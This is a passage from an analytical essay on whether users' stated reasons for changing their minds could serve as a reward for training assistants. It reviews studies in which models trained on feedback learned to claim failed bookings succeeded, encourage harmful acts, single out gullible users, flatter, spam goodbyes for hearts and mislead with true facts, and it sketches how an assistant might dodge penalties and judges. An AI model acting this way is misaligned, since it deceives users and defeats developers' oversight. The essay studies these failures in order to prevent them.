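An assistant could game the new-case test by working through likely cases during the conversation. If the interface always asked about a garden centre, the assistant would learn to mention garden centres. With a large and changing set of cases, it would have to explain when the argument holds and when it fails, which a developer would want anyway. This is an advantage over the copying discount, where the assistant's best response is just to get users to reword what it said.

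However, the assistant shouldn't choose the test cases, because it would have a strong incentive to pick only bakeries. In Batista and Griffiths' rule-finding task, only 8.4% of people succeeded when the chatbot picked examples to fit their current guess, far fewer than with random examples.

Passing the test also doesn't make the argument sound, because people can apply a mistake to new cases. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had classified simulated medical images with a biased AI's advice repeated its errors when they worked without it.

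### Withholding the summary at random

A developer can measure how much the assistant's closing summary adds to the score by deleting it from a random half of conversations. Suppose the average match is 0.80 with the summary and 0.55 without it, while 60% of users pass the new-case test either way. The summary would then be adding 0.25 to the score through wording alone. If the pass rate also fell without the summary, say to 45%, users would have been learning something from it, and the developer would have a reason to keep it.

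If match scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, this comparison needs about 560 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Like the earlier tests that withheld arguments from some users, it works only on averages.

To turn the test into a defence, the developer could reward the assistant only for conversations in which users didn't see the summary. The assistant could respond by moving the line to the middle of its message or repeating it throughout. Going by the explanations on Change My View, users might be less likely to echo an earlier line, but repetition could make up for that. Deleting a random sentence from the assistant's messages would be harder to evade, but it would sometimes remove a step the argument needs and leave a user with a worse explanation than the assistant could have given.

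### Penalising claims about the user's reasons

The developer could also have a second model flag every message in which the assistant tells users what they think or what persuaded them, and reduce the reward for each one. This targets the worst of the coaching directly, and messages such as "It sounds as though the point about walking is what changed your mind" are fairly easy to recognise.

"What usually changes people's minds is the point about walking" is a harder case for the penalty. It makes no claim about Pilar and may even be true, but she can see from it just as clearly what to answer. An assistant under this penalty would probably drift towards remarks about "most shopkeepers" or "people who look into this".

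Shen and colleagues' tests, described earlier, give some reason for caution, because the results of prompts for detecting manipulative tactics didn't track how far people's beliefs moved. A model should find claims about the user's reasons more easily than manipulation in general, since they are a narrower target. But if fewer messages are flagged over time, the assistant may just be influencing users in ways nobody had thought to flag.

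The penalty would also discourage good listening. If Ruth writes that she had assumed most customers drive, the assistant should be able to ask, "So you were expecting the shops to lose most of their trade?" A developer could exempt anything that users have already expressed, but the assistant could then ask Pilar whether people walk on her street, wait for her to answer "some do", and build a whole reason on that answer.

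### Good teachers supply words too

An obvious objection is that teachers also give pupils the term, the definition and a sentence to remember it by. Nobody accuses a child of being coached for writing that plants use light to make sugar, and many people repeat a sentence before they understand it. Pilar may be at an early stage of learning, and an assistant that avoided clear summaries to protect a score would be a worse assistant.

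This seems right for presenting and summarising arguments. Both AI groups in the essay experiment had access to the same model, and the group that had to commit to a position before arguing with the model did no worse afterwards than people without AI. Words supplied by an assistant don't seem harmful in themselves, at least when people have to do something with them. The group that argued with the model also wrote more, spent longer on it and reported more effort, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped.

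The interface could ask for the user's reason after the arguments but before the summary, so that the summary could help Pilar without affecting her score. An assistant might respond by putting its catchiest line into the argument itself, so the developer would still need random deletions to check for that.

Teachers also work under conditions that an assistant often doesn't. Someone else usually sets the exam, and a decent exam requires pupils to use what they have learned. The answer about plants is settled, whereas the effect of a bicycle lane on Hamid's street is uncertain and depends partly on things he knows and the assistant doesn't. Pupils also come to class to be taught, while many users come to an assistant for something else.

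The defence fails once the assistant starts telling users what convinced them. A teacher can reasonably point out the most important step in a proof, but she would be overstepping if she told a pupil that this step had convinced him and then gave him marks for agreeing. She knows more than he does about the proof, but not about what he was thinking. Pilar's knowledge of her own reasons is also imperfect, as the choice-blindness experiments show, but the assistant has only her messages to go on. If it tells her what to report, the developer ends up scoring the assistant's guess about her reasons.

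## What a model learns when it is trained on user feedback

Whether an assistant would learn to coach its users depends on how training responds to the reward. The closest evidence comes from training on simpler signals such as the thumbs-up, which, like a concession, includes no reason.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first detailed demonstration of what such training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings:

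- **Therapy:** the user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft, and wants encouragement.
- **Booking:** the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that gives away their political views.

A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the assistant to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

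Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it told a pharmacist that her plan to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money was clever, and advised her to watch the inventory. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

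The researchers built some of these incentives into the settings. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took harmful advice enjoyed the result and rated later replies higher. So the experiment shows what this training can produce, but not how often it would do so with real users.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only some of the users being "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

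The assistant identified gameable users from background notes, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up where half of the users were gameable, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, yet the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another version, nothing distinguished the two groups until they replied. The assistant then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

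Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language didn't reveal the problem, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. When a model from this setting wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

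Before training, they also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge missed much of this, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

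### What happened with real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on heart reactions from real users. Users give a heart to only about one message in 1,000, so the researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one. Its predictions made up part of the reward, and the rest covered helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

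| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows the chatbot gaming its reward. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. This was much milder than the behaviour in the simulations, but it emerged from training on ordinary users' feedback, with a reward that also counted helpfulness and safety.

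The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The GPT‑4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including ones to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In a shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes measurements that separate the effect of the ratings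 from that of the other changes, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the sole cause.

Later work suggests that people do not simply reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much replies agreed with users' claims in three large datasets of human preferences. In one dataset, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

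Much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims. For false or unsupported claims, the result depended on who judged the replies and how. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on a public site for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests that a developer can reduce the problem by choosing raters carefully. But the researchers didn't train a model on these preferences, and even a small preference can matter once training amplifies it.

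### Training on what listeners thought

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer to training on reasons. They had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 characters. Each character wrote down their thoughts about two competing messages and then chose one. One version of each model trained only on the messages that most of the audience chose. Another also learned to predict the thoughts the characters had written down.

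Learning from the written thoughts made the messages slightly more successful on average, but no more honest. The tests covered both models and five kinds of bad behaviour, such as misdescribing a product or spreading disinformation. The version that had learned from written thoughts behaved worse than the other version in six of the ten comparisons, better in three and equally badly in one.

The result suggests that knowing an audience's reasons isn't enough to keep a persuader honest, though some of the differences were small. It doesn't show what a reason-match reward would do, because the models learned to predict the thoughts and weren't rewarded for changing them.

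### What might carry over to reasons

These experiments used ratings, hearts and choices rather than stated reasons, so the rest of this argument is inference. A reward based on stated reasons would share three features with those signals.

The user would still control the signal, and the assistant would still influence the user. The chatbot trained on hearts learned to say goodbye because people give hearts as they leave. Concessions also end conversations, so an assistant trained on them might learn to offer people like Owen an easy way to stop talking. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's replies. A group of users could similarly submit matching reasons to get the assistant to repeat an argument.

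Some users would still be easier to lead. Suppose coaching raises the match score by 0.5 for users who will repeat any reason they hear, but lowers it by 0.1 for everyone else, because it annoys them. If 2% of users are easily led, coaching everyone changes the average score by

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.088

An assistant that couldn't tell users apart would therefore learn not to coach. One that could tell them apart would coach only the 2% and gain 0.01 on average. If the assistant is unsure, and p is the chance that a user is easily led, coaching pays when

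0.5 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above one in six. The assistant would then coach some people it had misjudged, much as Williams and colleagues' model behaved harmfully with 20% of the users who weren't gameable.

Assistants respond to information about the user even without this incentive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average.

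Finally, the judge would still see only text. A filter for coached reasons might catch the obvious ones but miss subtler hints, just as the booking filter removed lies but left attempts to put users off.

### What might make reasons harder to game

Giving a reason takes more effort than giving a thumbs-up. The user has to write something that fits the conversation, and someone who is merely pleased or bored may not bother.

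Training can reinforce only what the assistant happens to try. The harmful strategies in Williams and colleagues' model arose from random variation in its replies. That variation would be less likely to produce a plan with several steps, such as planting a phrase early and prompting the user to repeat it later. But this offers little protection against the simplest form of coaching, because Pilar needed only one good closing line, and assistants often end with a summary anyway.

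Reasons would also give developers better evidence to inspect. A thumbs-up looks the same however the assistant got it, but developers would notice if a thousand users wrote almost the same sentence. In the booking setting, if a user explained a good rating with "because my flight is booked", anyone who checked the booking log would see that the assistant had deceived the user.

Writing a reason takes more effort than giving a heart, so if users give hearts to one message in 1,000, they will probably write reasons even less often. A developer might then have to predict the reasons, as Han and colleagues predicted hearts, and train the assistant on the predictions. Their predictor was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. A predictor of reason-match scores might similarly favour replies that look easy to quote, whether or not anyone understands them.

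### An experiment that would test this

Researchers could compare the rewards by training copies of the same model. One copy would train on concessions (c), one on reason-match scores (M) and one on changes in related propositions (S). A fourth would train on the assistant's conduct, such as accuracy and fair presentation of both sides, and an untrained copy would be the baseline.

The training could use simulated users. The network-based simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* would suit the experiment better than a plain language model, because its users are less swayed by repetition alone and it already tracks related beliefs. It also includes users who respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority. The researchers could add a small group, perhaps 2%, who repeat any reason they hear.

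They would then have each model talk to real people about low-stakes subjects and measure two outcomes:

- **Coaching rate:** the share of conversations in which the assistant tells users what convinced them, asks a leading question or offers a ready-made reply. Raters would judge this without knowing which model wrote the messages.
- **Understanding:** the share of people who can correctly apply the argument to new cases, such as the station bakery and the garden centre, compared with people who never heard it.

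The test on people is essential because the researchers would decide how readily the simulated users repeated reasons, and coaching that worked on them in training might fail on people or work better than expected. Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly for ethical reasons, so this test would need informed consent and a full explanation afterwards.

About 390 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in understanding from 45% to 55%. Detecting a rise in coaching from 10% to 15% would take about 690 conversations per model. The researchers should also compare copies that have drifted equally far from the original, and train each copy several times, because a model might find or miss a trick by luck in a single run.

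| Coaching by the reason-match model, compared with the untrained one | Users' understanding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | No better | The model has learned to game the score |
| More | Better | Some of the coaching teaches, or better explanations came with it |
| No more | Better | The reward works at this level of training |
| No more | No better | The reward had little effect, or raters missed subtler coaching |

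The evidence so far suggests that the reason-match model would coach users the most, while the model trained on related propositions would start arguing for those propositions directly. An overall average might hide these effects, so the researchers should report results separately for people who tend to defer to the assistant.

### Whether to train on these measures at all

A developer could instead use stated reasons and related propositions only to compare finished models, not to train them. Han and colleagues come closest to testing both uses. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained directly on hearts, predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. The repeated goodbyes appeared once the researchers trained on the predictions.

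The predictions still had some use, since users did give more hearts, but the extra hearts were a poorer sign of a good conversation. A reason-match score might likewise keep rising after training while becoming a worse and worse measure of whether users had understood anything.

The GPT-4o case also suggests that developers lose a measure as an independent check when they train on it. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both in the reward and in its A/B tests, which compare a new model with the old one on a small share of users. The test results looked good, and OpenAI released the update although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. A model trained to raise user ratings was always likely to do well in a test based on them. A developer who trained on users' stated reasons would likewise lose those reasons as an independent check.

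Using a measure only for evaluation still creates some pressure toward coaching, because a developer who releases the highest-scoring of ten candidates may pick one that happens to coach. That pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training, which took Han and colleagues roughly 10,000 steps.

The argument for training on understanding is that measuring it doesn't by itself improve it. An assistant trained only to be accurate might write correct explanations that Owen doesn't read and Pilar doesn't follow. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation because people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising models for users' well-being and criticises optimising narrowly for short-term approval. A reward for understanding fits that aim better than one for thumbs-ups.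 Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that user ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A small weight might capture some of the benefit. Han and colleagues reported no visible gaming at a weight of 0.1, though this seems generous because "bye" had become almost three times as common.

A reward based on the assistant's conduct avoids the central problem because the user's answer doesn't affect the score. In the bicycle-lane conversation, the assistant would be rewarded for mentioning that shops selling bulky goods may depend on parking, whatever Hamid wrote afterwards. It would gain nothing by telling Pilar what had convinced her. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will grade it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

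Judges that score an assistant's conduct can also reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes preferred replies with more potential to distort users' beliefs or decisions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges with written criteria for 20 values that sounded desirable, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 steps, models trained towards these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and models trained towards their opposites did so in 36.9%. Criteria for randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the wording of the criteria matters. A judge that rewards "presenting both sides" could similarly teach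 an assistant to add a weak objection to every argument.

A developer could combine the two approaches. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. The developer could likewise count the reason-match score only in conversations that pass checks for accuracy and coaching, although the booking experiment shows that such checks can miss a lot.

For now, the case for using these measures only for evaluation seems stronger, because researchers have already seen models game user feedback, while the benefits of training on reasons remain hypothetical. If the proposed experiment showed that the reason-match model coached no more than the conduct-trained one and that its users did better on new cases, developers would have good grounds to include stated reasons in the reward, at least at a small weight.

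## Stated reasons that match false arguments

Suppose a survey of Ruth's high street finds that most customers drive there. Argument 1, that most arrive on foot, was false, perhaps because the assistant relied on a bad source. Ruth never sees the survey. Her explanation still matches the argument and scores 0.9, and her ratings of the café and pavement claims still give an S of 25. Nobody coached her, and she is right about what changed her mind, but she is now more confident of something false.

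A reason-match score measures how much of an argument the user absorbed. Whether the user is better off depends on the argument. An experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that rewarding a high score often wouldn't favour the truth unless someone checked the arguments. If false arguments persuaded people much less than true ones, the reward would favour the truth without that check, and a developer might be able to skip it.

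### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, unlike the believers in the debunking experiments described earlier. Each participant chose a theory they thought might be true or false, and the analysis kept those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory.

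The researchers ran three experiments with 2,724 people in total, using a different version of the AI in each. The table shows the average change in belief and the accuracy of the AI's claims. To score accuracy, one language model listed the AI's factual claims and another, with live web search, rated each from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
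|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +14 | −12 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +12 | −13 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +5 | −11 | 90 | 91 |

In the first experiment, belief in a conspiracy theory rose by nearly 14 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The researchers had removed the model's safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence, but the standard model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and about as successfully.

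Participants also preferred the AI that argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). They found both versions about equally unbiased. The researchers suggest that an AI arguing against a theory has to challenge something participants already find partly credible, while one arguing for it can agree with them. Asking users to rate the arguments wouldn't have exposed the weaker evidence.

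Some conspiracies are real, and participants chose their own theories, so a few of those who became more convinced may have moved towards the truth. The researchers use the theories as a stand-in for claims that are probably false.

### How the three rewards would treat a deceived user

Rewarding any concession that comes with a reason would clearly reward successful deception. The match score probably would too, although the researchers didn't ask participants why they changed their minds.

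In one conversation in the paper, a participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI claimed that the spraying also harmed health and the environment, and the participant replied that it "looks like it affects more than behavior". Their confidence rose to 99%. A matcher would find the AI's argument in that reply even if it ignored reasons the participant already had, because the original theory was only about behaviour.

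Subtracting the match with other transcripts was meant to remove credit for generic reasons, but it could make the problem of false arguments worse, because it also favours fabricated evidence over a well-known true argument. When a quarter of the comparison transcripts contained argument 1, the subtraction lowered the score for Ruth's reason from 0.90 to 0.60. If the assistant had invented the argument on the spot, none of those transcripts would have contained it, and the score would have fallen only to 0.80.

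Asking users to rate related propositions doesn't solve the problem either. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that belief in conspiracy theories the AI hadn't discussed rose after it argued for one theory and fell after it argued against one. The rises were small, at least with the standard model. Still, a developer who rewarded shifts in the direction the argument implied would give the assistant extra reward for spreading the error. Checking whether a user's ratings are consistent wouldn't help, since people can reason consistently from a false premise.

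### Multiplying the score by accuracy

A developer could have a fact-checker score the assistant's claims and set the reward to

M × V

where V is the average accuracy of the claims, from 0 to 1. With the standard model's averages and equal match scores, an assistant arguing for a conspiracy theory would earn 0.77 ÷ 0.89, or about 87% as much as one arguing against it. It could make up the difference by raising its match score from 0.70 to 0.81. With the averages from the experiment that demanded accurate claims, it would earn 99% as much.

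The penalty is small because most of the claims for conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the first experiment, only about 20% of them scored below 40, compared with 10% of the claims against. A stricter developer could withhold the reward whenever any claim scores below 40, but a conversation contained about 40 claims on average. If each claim against a theory had an independent 10% chance of a low score, the share of those conversations that earned anything would be

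0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%

Errors probably cluster, so more would pass in practice. But the rule would still penalise long, honest answers, and an assistant could avoid the penalty by making fewer checkable claims.

It may be better to check only the argument that the user's reason matches. Ruth's 0.9 would then fall to nearly zero once the checker found the survey, whatever else the assistant had got right. The checker would also have only one or two claims to check per conversation. But users can credit the wrong argument. An assistant could persuade someone with a false claim and end on a true one that is easy to repeat, and the check would cover only the true one. A developer would therefore also have to check some of the other claims.

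Checking every claim is a lot of work. The researchers' system separately looked up each of the 95,705 claims from the three experiments. At 40 claims per conversation, a million training conversations would need 40 million checks. Checking five random claims from each conversation would reduce that to five million, but if eight of the 40 claims were false, the five checks would miss all eight about 31% of the time.

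The checker can also be wrong. The researchers cite earlier work in which its verdicts agreed closely with those of human fact-checkers, but training would reward an assistant for finding false claims that the checker accepts.

### True claims that mislead

Telling the model to use only accurate claims took one change to its instructions and worked well. It cut the average rise in conspiracy belief from 12 points to 5 and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to support a theory, it didn't really do so. Often it began by arguing for the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so the average rise in the others was roughly

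(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8 points

The researchers report a 67% reduction in the effect among these remaining conversations, but their own averages imply a reduction of about one-third. Rewarding persuasion could also weaken the instruction, because an assistant would persuade more people if it ignored the instruction.

The researchers call the remaining effect paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. In the bicycle-lane example, suppose that after a lane opened on a comparable street, sales rose at three of the 12 shops and fell at the other nine. The assistant tells Ruth only about the three. Everything it tells her is true, so V is 1.

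Suppose also that a shop's sales have a 60% chance of rising if lanes are harmless and a 30% chance if lanes hurt shops, independently of the other shops. Ruth starts out 80% confident that lanes hurt shops, which is odds of 4 to 1. If she takes the three shops for a random sample, her odds become

4 × (0.3 ÷ 0.6)³ = 0.5

which is a confidence of 33%. With all 12 shops, they would be

4 × (0.3 ÷ 0.6)³ × (0.7 ÷ 0.4)⁹ ≈ 77

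which is about 99%. The true statements have moved her a long way in the wrong direction, and her reason would match them perfectly.

The rule-finding experiment by Batista and Griffiths was similar. When the chatbot chose number triples to fit people's guesses, every triple also satisfied the real rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors. People's confidence rose by 9.5 points on average, whereas it fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random valid triples.

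Models can slant evidence without leaving anything out. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. Each model summarised them once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. But in every configuration, favourable facts tended to move earlier and the wording became more favourable to the institution, such as "just $8,900" instead of a maximum of $8,900. With only six facts, the models had little reason to omit any. An assistant with hundreds to choose from might rely on omission much more.

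A judge could look for this directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to detect paltering separately from unverified claims. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accept rumours that a series of true posts suggests but doesn't establish, and that checking whether the posts directly support the rumour improves their decisions. Neither approach would necessarily catch the assistant's omission, because a judge without information about the other nine shops can't tell that they are missing.

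Another option is to test the impression the user took away. The developer picks a related proposition with a known answer, such as "Sales fell at most of the shops on that street", and scores

improvement = (error before)² − (error after)²

where the error is the distance between the user's probability and the truth. If Ruth goes from 0.70 to 0.30 on this true claim, her score is 0.3² − 0.7² = −0.40. Unlike S, this score penalises a change in the wrong direction even if the assistant's argument implied it, and it doesn't matter whether the assistant used a lie, an omission or a slanted phrase. But the developer needs the full sales figures, and the assistant could still mislead Ruth about anything the questions don't cover.

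### When there is no fact to check

Some disagreements are about values. A fact-checker can't settle whether safer cycling is worth a harder trip for an elderly customer who can't walk far, but the developer still has to choose a value for V. If V is 1 when there is nothing to check, the assistant can protect its reward by steering the conversation from sales figures to fairness. If V is 0, the assistant will learn to avoid moral questions even when the user asks one. Leaving these conversations out of training removes both incentives, but also any chance to improve how the assistant handles such questions.

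The facts about a recent event may not be available yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a debunking chatbot soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Even the investigators had little information at that stage, as New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* notes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to admit when there wasn't enough evidence to draw a conclusion. An average over factual claims gives no particular credit for that admission, although it may be the most accurate response an assistant can give.

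### Whether the truth has an advantage

Large changes of belief in the first conspiracy experiment favoured the truth, though the averages don't reveal this. Belief moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction for 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory produced more small changes. The researchers think the truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of belief.

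A developer could use this by rewarding only large changes. An assistant arguing against a conspiracy theory would then be rewarded twice as often as one arguing for it. But this would still reward the AI for pushing 8% of people at least 40 points towards a conspiracy theory, and it would encourage dramatic persuasion on every subject. Costello and colleagues made the comparison after seeing the data, and they call for more research before anyone relies on it. Starting points may also explain part of the gap, since someone who starts at 65 has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by 40.

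Correction had a stronger effect. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. This suggests having a separate model challenge the assistant's claims and rewarding the assistant only for the change in belief that remains afterward.

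The experiment doesn't show that such a reward would favour the truth, because only participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory received a correction. People who had heard accurate arguments might also have changed their minds back if a second AI had warned them that the first was misleading and then argued the other side. A fair test would challenge both groups equally hard, without telling either that the first AI had deceived them.

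## Asking again later, without the assistant

Most of the measures so far use answers that people give within minutes of a conversation, while the assistant's wording is fresh or still on the screen. A developer could instead wait until three weeks after the bicycle-lane conversation, then have a survey company ask Ruth and Pilar how likely they think it is that bicycle lanes hurt shops, and why. The company would also give them a new problem, asking what they would need to know to predict whether a museum's café will lose customers when the museum closes its car park.

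As with the station bakery and the garden centre, Ruth should be able to apply the argument about customers on foot even if she has forgotten the assistant's words. Pilar's line about footfall won't help her.

The delay alone might not distinguish understanding the argument from remembering a phrase. "Footfall doesn't need parking" is short and catchy, so Ruth could easily remember it for three weeks, and she could forget an argument she once understood well. The museum problem probably matters more than the wait.

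### What to ask

*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a paper on designing AI tutors for mathematics, summarises the main findings of research on learning. People retain more when they recall material than when they reread it, and what they learn this way transfers only to tasks that use the same relation or principle. A question about the museum's parking charges would mention parking but not require the argument, so a wrong answer would reveal little.

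A user who explains their view after ten days will probably remember the explanation better at two months, because recalling a reason strengthens the memory of it. The developer should therefore ask different people at each date.

Even users who remember an argument may not think to use it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites older research in which people seldom noticed without a prompt that a rule they knew applied to a new case. A developer could remind a random half of users about the argument before asking about the museum. If the reminded users do much better than the rest, users remember the argument but don't recognise when it applies.

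Science teachers sometimes use two-part questions, which ask for an answer and then for the reason behind it. One for Pilar might ask whether a garden centre on a ring road would suffer if it lost its parking, and then offer four reasons:

- Nearly all its visitors come by car.
- Shops live off footfall, which doesn't need parking.
- Cyclists rarely buy plants.
- Drivers can use the side streets.

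A random guesser has a one in two chance of getting the yes-or-no part right and a one in eight chance of getting both parts right. Over two such questions, those chances fall to one in four and one in 64.

A student can beat those odds without understanding anything by reading the reasons first and working back to the answer, or by choosing the option that repeats a phrase from the lesson. The second reason in the list would mislead students who match phrases, and Pilar would probably choose it. But if the same question keeps coming up, students can memorise the correct pair. Other ways of getting the right answer can also take the place of learning. Trattner cites research on computer tutors in which students who clicked through the hints to reach the answer learned less.

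Trattner's own proposed test is harder to pass from memory. It separates tasks people can complete by copying a correct verdict from tasks that require checking the evidence. In the main example, the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial studied trained athletes. Anyone can copy the verdict "the evidence is insufficient", so Trattner asks which change to the trial would alter it: studying adults who don't exercise, studying younger athletes, or running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight. Only the first would, and people can't work that out from the verdict alone.

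In the bicycle-lane version, the question would be which new finding should make the user worry about the shops again. Ruth should pick a survey showing that most customers drive. Trattner has only simulated the theory, so nobody knows yet how well such questions would work with real users.

### A month of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, by Rani, Danry and colleagues, comes close to this design. The researchers recruited 105 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 who had failed attention checks, which left 67. Each person took part in three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each session had three steps:

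1. The participant judges whether four news items, each a headline with an image, are real or fake. Two are real and two are AI-generated.
2. The participant discusses each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, then judges it again. The chatbot, GPT-4o with web search, argues with people who were wrong and supports people who were right.
3. The participant judges four new items without the chatbot.

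The chatbot raised accuracy on the items under discussion by 21.3 percentage points on average. People who had started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations. But accuracy on the new items in the third step fell from session to session, and by week 4 it was 15.3 points lower than in week 0. Nearly all of the fall was on fake items.

The 15.3-point fall, which the researchers emphasize most, comes from a test people took straight after using the chatbot. The delayed test came at the start of each later session, two weeks after the previous conversation. Compared with the start of the study, accuracy on the delayed test was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. So there is no sign that people learned to spot fakes, and only weak evidence of a lasting decline in their ability.

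The study also had no group that judged the news without ever using the chatbot. The researchers think short-term dependence or fatigue may explain the fall within sessions, but they can't tell which without a comparison group. People could also have become bored with the task by the third session.

Participants' own accounts of what they had learned would have misled a developer. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as initially sceptical but more trusting of the AI over time. One of them denied in week 0 that the AI had taught them anything, but by week 4 said it had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. That reason is specific and sensible, yet the group as a whole was no better at judging new items.

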